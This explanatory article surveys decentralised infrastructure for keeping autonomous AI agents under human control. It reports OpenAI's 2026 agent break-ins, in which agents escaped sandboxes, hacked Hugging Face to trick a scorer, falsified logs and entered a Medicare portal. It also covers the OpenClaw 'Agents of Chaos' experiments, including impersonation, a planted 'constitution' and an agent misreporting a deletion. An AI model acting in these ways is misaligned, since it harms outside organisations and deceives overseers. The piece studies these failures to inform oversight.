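# Decentralised infrastructure for keeping autonomous AI agents under human control

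## What human control means and what can be decentralised

An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, without a person approving each step. Some engineers and researchers want to keep such agents answerable to people through decentralised infrastructure, meaning hardware, software and shared rules that no single company or government controls. Others expect the same infrastructure to host agents that nobody can stop. The disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, because "control" and "decentralised" can each mean several things.

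A user asks a travel-booking agent for a train to Paris and two nights in a hotel, sets a limit of £500 and hands over her card details. The agent searches, compares fares, fills in forms and pays. The user is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The *operator* is whoever runs the agent and can change or stop it, in this case the company that hosts it. If she had installed the agent on her own laptop, she would be both principal and operator.

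*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from older software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts directly on the railway's website. It can also work from vague instructions, while a conventional program needs exact ones. The traveller never said whether a 5 a.m. departure was acceptable, so the agent decided for her when it chose the train.

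In business use, firms often share the operator's role. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and looks closely at HubSpot Breeze, which companies use to build agents for their own office work. HubSpot supplies the platform, the customer configures the agent, and OpenAI provides the underlying model. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see or control what the other contributes.

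### Why approving every step stops working

The simplest safeguard is to ask the principal before each action. This works well enough for booking one trip: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, waits for approval at checkout. It becomes difficult when there are many actions to approve. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from one of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026, and that no person had directed them one by one. At ten seconds per decision, a reviewer would need about 49 hours of continuous work to approve them all. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem in ordinary programming work, where review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at the same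 time.

People reviewing an agent's actions stop paying attention well before they run out of time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking at what they are approving. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic check that reviews each action before it runs blocked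 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout, but the people who got through fifty requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

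Asking people to approve plans instead of single steps may be a remedy. In the same source, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of single steps. People do exercise judgement when the question is big enough. The traveller gets more control from spending a minute on "Paris, under £500, no overnight connections" than from spending it on sixty clicks.

Automatic checks also need oversight. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic supplies both the agent and the check. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. A separate classifier technically satisfies that rule, but it gives little assurance to a user who distrusts the company that supplies both.

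### Tracking and tracing

A person who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop but has very little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, analysed the difference between being in the loop and having control for autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners had already adopted "meaningful human control" as the standard that such weapons should meet, but policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based theirs on Fischer and Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted these two requirements into conditions for human control of machines.

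Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means that it would act on a relevant reason if that reason were present and behave differently if it were absent. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. It did so because the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

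A travel-booking agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it always picks the cheapest fare, and for months that happens to be a direct train. The traveller is content, although the agent ignores everything she cares about except price. She will find out the first time it books a nine-hour connection because it is £4 cheaper.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one human who designs, deploys or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash and still be to blame for it, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

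The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders bear the responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, which leaves a *responsibility gap*. The same gap could easily arise with an AI agent that books travel. The developer knows that text hidden on a hostile web page can hijack the agent but considers the purchase the customer's responsibility, while the customer knows that the card is hers but has never heard of such attacks.

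This account does not require a person to be close to the action. A principal who sets limits on Monday can be in control of a purchase on Friday. The reasons a system tracks also need not be the user's own. A self-driving car can remain under meaningful human control by tracking the traffic rules that public authorities set, even where its driver would read them more loosely. Control does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and so does a fraudster whose agent does exactly what he wants.

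### An agent nobody controls, or agents that a few control

Interest in who controls AI agents comes from two fears. One is that an agent will have no responsible person behind it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe two ways this could happen: a malicious user could release an agent and hide their involvement, or an AI system with no human principal could run itself on poorly monitored computers. In either case, the people it harms have no recourse. They think cryptocurrency makes the problem worse, because an agent shut out of ordinary banking could use a payment system with no identity checks and no way to reverse a transaction.

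Punishing the agent would not fill the gap. As DeBardeleben observes, an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can modify or terminate it, but only people and institutions can face consequences in the ordinary sense, so nobody faces them if no person or institution can be found.

The other fear is that a few companies or states will control everyone's agents. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A price rise, outage or fault in one of them affects every product built on it. Nottingham writes in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that whoever holds such a position can watch what people do (the "panopticon effect") and shape or deny it (the "chokepoint effect").

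DeBardeleben describes a use of the second power. The US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. People worried about dangerous systems may find it reassuring that a government and a company could withdraw two models completely. But the suspension also cut off American users, whom the order did not cover, and none of the people affected had a say in it.

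The central difficulty is that a switch for stopping runaway agents also lets its holder cut off law-abiding ones, while removing the switch protects law-abiding users and runaway agents alike. Nottingham, who works on internet standards, sees some value in centralisation because a central institution gives the public one place to focus its limited attention and can impose controls that most people want. He worries most about centralisation that has no checks or accountability and where nobody can displace the party in charge.

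### Four things to decentralise

A system is decentralised in some respect when no party can decide that matter alone, so the word means little unless the matter is specified. For agents, there are at least four such matters: where the model runs, who holds the keys, who checks the agent, and who makes the rules. Real systems decentralise different combinations of these.

Running the model is the most visible of these. Seven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey have an open-source framework, the program that passes instructions to the model and carries out the model's commands. Anyone can install such a framework on a laptop, but if it sends every request to GPT or Claude, the model still runs on one company's servers, and that company can refuse service. An *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, removes that dependence, although the company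 that trained it still chose what went into it.

Keys are the secret codes that let an agent log in, sign and pay. A family could set up its travel account so that any payment above £500 needs the keys of two out of three relatives, while a single firm runs the agent. The firm could stop the agent but could not make those larger payments without the relatives' keys.

Many parties can check that rules are followed even when only a few set them. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each testing new entries against the same rules. In an upgrade called the merge, Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, switched to a way of reaching agreement that uses far less electricity. The change required coordinated effort and governance, which Nottingham describes as a form of centralisation, though one that most people consider benign.

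Internet names are an example of the reverse, with shared rule-making over a single list. ICANN, the body that oversees the list, includes representatives of users, governments and network operators. There is only one list because a web address has to lead everybody to the same place.

A decentralised system can also become centralised after it has been designed. E-mail lets anyone run a server, but fighting spam has made running one laborious, so most people leave it to a large provider. If a large provider's filter rejects a small server's messages, the small server's operator has little recourse. Nottingham warns that efforts to decentralise often just move central control elsewhere, such as to governance or to the one piece of software that everybody uses.

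### Agent infrastructure and its building blocks

Most work on AI safety aims to improve the agent, for example by training it to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues proposed a complement called *agent infrastructure*, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world and what it can do to others. They compare training an agent to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had similarly argued that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

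Agent infrastructure has three purposes in this scheme. It *attributes* actions and properties to particular agents and the people behind them. It *shapes interactions*, for instance by letting a supervisor intervene or by enforcing a deal between two agents. It also helps people *detect and remedy harm* through incident reports and ways to undo an agent's actions. Better training cannot provide attribution, because however well the travel agent behaves, the hotel cannot tell from its behaviour whether any human will answer for the booking.

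Attribution relies largely on the *digital signature*, a mathematical mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with a matching public key. ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, so the site can confirm where the request came from. It was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey to do so, and six others presented themselves as ordinary browsers. A signature proves which key made it, but not that the key's rightful owner was using the key or that the action was wise.

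A *tamper-evident log* records actions in a form that exposes later changes. Each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every link that follows. Someone other than the log's owner must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, or the owner could rewrite the whole chain undetected. Even an intact log may contain entries that were false when the agent's software wrote them.

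The hotel may also want to know what program it is dealing with. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running inside or what that program did. An agent on a stranger's computer can use this to prove that nobody has swapped its software. The proof depends on the security of the chip and the maker's keys, so the hotel must trust the manufacturer instead of the computer's owner, which is the kind of shift Nottingham describes.

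Evidence can reveal too much. The traveller might want to show that her budget covers a suite without telling the hotel how much she could pay. A *zero-knowledge proof* does this by establishing that a statement is true and disclosing nothing else. The statement must be precise, so a proof can show that the budget is at least £500 but not that the agent acted in her interest.

One tool for shaping interactions is the *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold and release money. It could keep the hotel's deposit and return it if a cancellation arrives before a set date, so neither side has to trust the other. According to Chan and colleagues, its main limitation is the kinds of transaction it can handle. A smart contract can't act on whether the room was clean unless a reliable source supplies that fact in digital form, and both parties then have to trust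 the source.

When something goes wrong, *revocation* withdraws an agent's permission, key or identity so that others stop accepting its actions. This isolates the agent, but its program may keep running. Revocation takes effect only where banks, websites and other agents check whether a key is still valid. If a bank checks once a day, a stolen key may keep working there for up to a day after it is revoked.

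None of these tools determines who should run the infrastructure, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it could strengthen the firms that already dominate. A large company might design its agent IDs so that they do not recognise its competitors' IDs. Certifiers can also be worthless. TRUSTe, a firm that awarded privacy seals to websites, often carried out no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Poor standards are also hard to replace once everyone depends on them. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country brought it down worldwide, because the protocol that directs internet traffic could not verify the provider's routing message. Adoption of a verifiable version has been slow.

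### Four questions for any safeguard

Whether control over an agent is central or spread out, four questions show what it amounts to in practice.

Agents differ in who can see what they do. Ten of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey give users a detailed record of actions, while twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. If an agent runs on a private computer, its owner and the parties it deals with may be the only ones who can observe it.

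Human control depends partly on who can stop an agent and how fast. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously, and some business platforms can only halt all their agents at once. Speed matters as much as authority, since a payment can go through in a second, before a committee that needs a day to agree can prevent it.

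A signature or a registered identity can lead investigators from an agent to a name. The tracing condition also requires that this person understood what the agent could do and accepted that they would be held responsible for its conduct.

A safeguard may slow the agent down, require a weaker model, limit the agent's autonomy or take up human attention. These losses are its *capability cost*. Anthropic reports that business users who let the automatic check replace manual approval complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that switched may already have been more productive. Hadfield and colleagues say that people who want to harness the power of agents must give up some oversight.

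## OpenAI's agent break-ins of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got into computers without permission, including Hugging Face's servers and an Australian government health portal. As both principal and operator, OpenAI set the tasks and ran the models, and nobody else could watch the agents at work or switch them off. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the Hugging Face break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

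### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can find and exploit security flaws. It runs these tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. It switches off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, so safety during the tests depends mostly on the isolation.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a message on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, although the agents were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, some had reached the open internet by a route OpenAI had not intended, and others had used strangers' login credentials to write files to Hugging Face. An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but OpenAI did not treat this as an emergency.

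A month later, on 26 June, agents took administrator control of an internal software service. This time a security tool flagged unusual traffic the next day. Staff on call traced the traffic to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. The agents carried on until their activity crashed the service late on 4 July. Responders then found signs of the takeover, shut the service down and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

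The tracing condition requires the same person to have both understanding and responsibility, but at OpenAI these were split between different people. The team that saw the messages in May knew something about how the agents were behaving. The leaders who handled the July outage were responsible for responding, but by OpenAI's account they did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

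### Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers. By 13 July they had done so on 41 machines, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which has 898 problems. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of these, and some of those 198 may have no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. They believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, but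 OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most of them joined it anyway and a few refused.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security software, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It also revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and went to the police. When it told the public on 16 July, it still did not know who had attacked it or which AI model they had used.

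On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own alarm went off over a separate attack on its internal systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so. Willison noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

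Switching the agents off took longer. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alarm, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. On 29 July they shut down a version they had missed.

### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged.

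OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded the episodes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of its safeguards and the quality of its response. The investigators took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They had no access to the other, an unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

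Wijk and colleagues knew that a report too unwelcome to OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions and report that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

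The published accounts are hard to reconcile on whether agents succeeded in falsifying logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small trials aimed at the scorer. OpenAI's technical report states that no such attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may be describing different logs, but an outsider who depends on the operator for every log has little way to check.

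On 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms with OpenAI, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these could include removing parts of a model's training data to see which parts caused the behaviour. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Only the developer has the training data, so even an independent investigation would depend on the company's cooperation.

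### The Medicare portal

The Australian break-in happened before the one at Hugging Face but came to light much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Before dawn on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

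OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government was responsible for some of the delay, since the news took nine days to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

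The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint about the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer made a similar admission to Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

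A stronger sandbox might not have prevented this break-in. The agent was researching medical spending, so it probably had legitimate access to the internet, and the problem was what it did with that access.

### American government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) lists two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. The agents read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed anything. "Break-in" is therefore too strong a word for these cases, although *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) describes the access as unauthorised.

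Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, also found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and reported them to OpenAI. It said that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce found further activity on federal and state websites, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

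Earlier in September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers saw signs that OpenAI staff had learned of this activity and shut the agents down, apparently without disclosing it. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 12 more affected websites. The link to OpenAI in these cases is probable but not certain.

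Willison also quotes a Reuters report in which four people familiar with the matter said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted widening its investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. By mid-October, according to a later Fortune article, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

### How long people waited to be told

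| Incident | Happened | OpenAI noticed | Others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from test environments | By 26 May | Late May | Public: August |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia: e-mail on 10 September, read on 11 September; public: 23 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Hugging Face: 20 July; public: 21 July |
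| SEC and Census Bureau websites | Summer | During a later review, date unknown | Public: 25 September |

Within about a day of its first alarm, OpenAI told Hugging Face that it was responsible. It told Services Australia at least 29 days after noting the breach, and 83 days after the breach happened. The longer delay may have an innocent explanation, since Hugging Face was a live emergency and OpenAI was working through an enormous backlog of old runs in August. But Services Australia needed the warning more, because it didn't know about the breach, whereas Hugging Face had already found and announced its own.

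### Would better oversight inside OpenAI have been enough?

OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In a test after the incident, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

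These results suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in without outside infrastructure. But the results are OpenAI's own, and it had improved its monitors in hindsight to detect behaviour that its staff had already identified.

An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff let the test continue after an accurate alarm on 27 June. OpenAI has since required staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds. If such a rule had applied in June, it might well have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

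The changes have considerably slowed OpenAI's work on capabilities. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It did this after a public embarrassment. A company that hasn't had one may find it easier to put off similar changes, and outsiders would have trouble knowing that it had.

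OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, and what happened over the next four weeks depended on its own decisions about disclosure. Better monitoring would therefore not have determined when it told Australia either.

The problem is not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

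### What the victims could do for themselves

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own servers six days before OpenAI's alarm went off. It did not need to know who was behind the attack, because a revoked password stops working for everyone. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare also kept the agent away from its non-public data, and the Department of Education's site withstood a cruder attempt. Defences like these would work equally well against an agent run by a criminal or one with no operator.

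However, they protect only the system they are on. After Hugging Face cut the agents off, agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal systems and by 19 July had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Only OpenAI could shut them down. Victims also differ greatly in their resources. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own specialists and hardware, while Services Australia learned of its breach from an e-mail twelve weeks later.

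Hugging Face's investigation gives some reason to decentralise where models run. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Attackers can also run open-weight models without a provider's filters. At that stage Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was using a hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and an anonymous person running the latter would have had little reason to contact Hugging Face.

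Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He would probably say so anyway, since his company's business is distributing open models, but the delays support his point about secrecy. OpenAI could probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack by itself. However, the public might not have learned about the other incidents, or learned as much about them, if Hugging Face had not raised the alarm and independent researchers had not kept looking.

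Responses outside OpenAI have included Proof-of-Control, an open standard proposed partly in answer to the break-ins, and a set of White House commitments. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty would exempt events during structured testing, such as the testing OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

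## Agents that people run on their own machines

Nobody outside OpenAI could switch off the agents that broke into other organisations' computers. If people ran agents on their own computers, no single company would hold that power, and each user would be both principal and operator. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, made this practical for enthusiasts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and its use spread quickly in early 2026.

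### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is an agent framework with no language model of its own. The owner installs it on a laptop, home server or rented machine, connects it to a model and gives it instructions through a messaging app. Mavračić writes in *Governing AI that actually listens* that OpenClaw agents watch inboxes, book travel, manage calendars and run commands on their owners' computers.

The agent keeps its memory and operating instructions in text files that it can edit, so a conversation can change how it behaves days later. By default, a timer starts it every half hour to go through a checklist, and it can schedule further jobs for itself, so it can keep working while its owner is asleep.

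The owner holds the passwords, can read the agent's files and can turn off the machine. The agent's safety depends largely on the owner's settings. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each installation serves one person, or a team whose members trust each other, because anyone who can message the agent can in effect use all its tools. In the standard single-owner setup, the agent runs commands without asking for approval, which the developers say is deliberate. They advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model.

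### The "Agents of Chaos" experiment

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when OpenClaw agents deal with people other than their owners. They gave each of six agents a rented virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had e-mail accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions, and some agents had administrator rights.

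For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Each agent's owner was the person who configured it and administered its machine, and everyone else was a non-owner. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents mostly resisted. The agents were less autonomous than their design allowed. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because the timers and scheduled jobs often failed to run.

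Even the owners did not control the model itself. When a researcher asked Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, or about research into censorship in language models, the answers broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot AI, which trained Quinn's model, Kimi, and hosted the copy Quinn was using. An owner with enough hardware could avoid such interruptions by running Kimi elsewhere, but the model would still behave as Moonshot had trained it to.

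### Short requests with no end

The fourth case began when two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The owner could stop an agent at once but had misread what it was doing.

The researchers then tried to cause a real loop. They first had a non-owner ask Ash to check its files until nothing was changing, and Ash sensibly stopped after about three minutes. The non-owner then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether that file went stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly predicted that this would waste resources and leave programs that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two programs running and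 offered to build a bigger version.

In another attempt, the non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

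That is a small amount of computing, since a good laptop can generate 60,000 tokens in about eleven minutes. The agents were also following an instruction that had no end point. The background programs are more worrying, because someone who did not own the machine made lasting changes to it with a brief request.

In the fifth case, a researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent kept a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The agents had not warned him about the growing load.

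Ordinary limits, such as a storage quota and an expiry date on background jobs, would probably have contained both problems. They work whether or not the model has good judgement, but the owner of a self-hosted agent has to think of them.

### Orders from the wrong person

In the seventh case, a researcher named Alex complained that Ash had published an account of its first week that named him and five other researchers without their consent. He rejected every remedy as too little. Ash offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it answered whenever somebody new addressed it, because it had no way to mute a conversation.

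After more than an hour of this, Ash's owner, Chris, told it that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

In the eighth case, a non-owner posed as "Chris" by changing his Discord display name, then gave Ash orders. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused. When the impostor opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion and accepted the name. It began preparing to shut down its system, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and accepted a change of administrator.

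Shapira and colleagues cite both cases as examples of agents that resist, mishandle or selectively apply human attempts to override them. "Resist" seems the wrong word, because Ash obeyed its real owner at once in the seventh case and obeyed an impostor in the eighth. Ash was too easy to override and could not reliably tell who had the right to do so.

A later test produced the opposite problem. A researcher e-mailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents recognised the trick and refused. They then asked Andy's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, but a thief controlling the account would also have confirmed this. They rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his account could not have regained their trust by talking to them.

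Chris could still have shut down the machines, because running an agent yourself gives you a way to stop it without having to convince it who you are. A digital signature on each order would have stopped the impostor, provided Chris kept his key safe. Shapira and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, which is to put the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions, although this works only on Discord.

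An agent's instructions need protection too. In the tenth case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document online. He added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Chris could have seen the link in Ash's memory file, but the researcher could change the linked text at any time without Chris knowing.

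An owner also needs to know when to step in, but the agents' reports were unreliable. In the first case, a non-owner asked Ash to delete an e-mail containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it wiped its local e-mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Chris found that the message was still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

### What the case reports can establish

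One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, as Shapira and colleagues argue. They do not try to estimate how often such failures occur, and nobody could calculate a rate from the published cases, because the researchers kept changing their approach and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several people had tried to impersonate Chris before one found the private-channel trick.

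The cases do not allow a fair comparison of the two models either. Ash, which ran on Kimi, was involved in most of the dramatic episodes, but it also received much of the attention. Doug and Mira ran on the same Claude model, yet when the same researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira, unprompted, that the researcher was probing them both, and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

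In guidance from May 2026, OpenClaw's developers describe a personal assistant with one trusted operator and warn against sharing it among hostile users. They could object, with some justification, that the attacks over Discord tested a use they do not support, since the researchers had deliberately let strangers talk to the agents. The objection is weaker for e-mail, because anyone can write to an address, so an assistant that handles its owner's correspondence will receive hostile messages even if it has only one owner.

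The software and models have also changed since February, so the old failures may now be rarer or more common. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports more recent evidence on reliability from ShellBench, a test by the OpenClaw Foundation, the nonprofit that now looks after the project. The test sets 100 everyday tasks among realistic e-mails, spreadsheets, receipts and calendar files. Agents running on leading models failed to finish about four in ten completely. Owners who delegate this kind of work still need to check the result, although an unfinished task is not necessarily dangerous.

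### Buterin's setup

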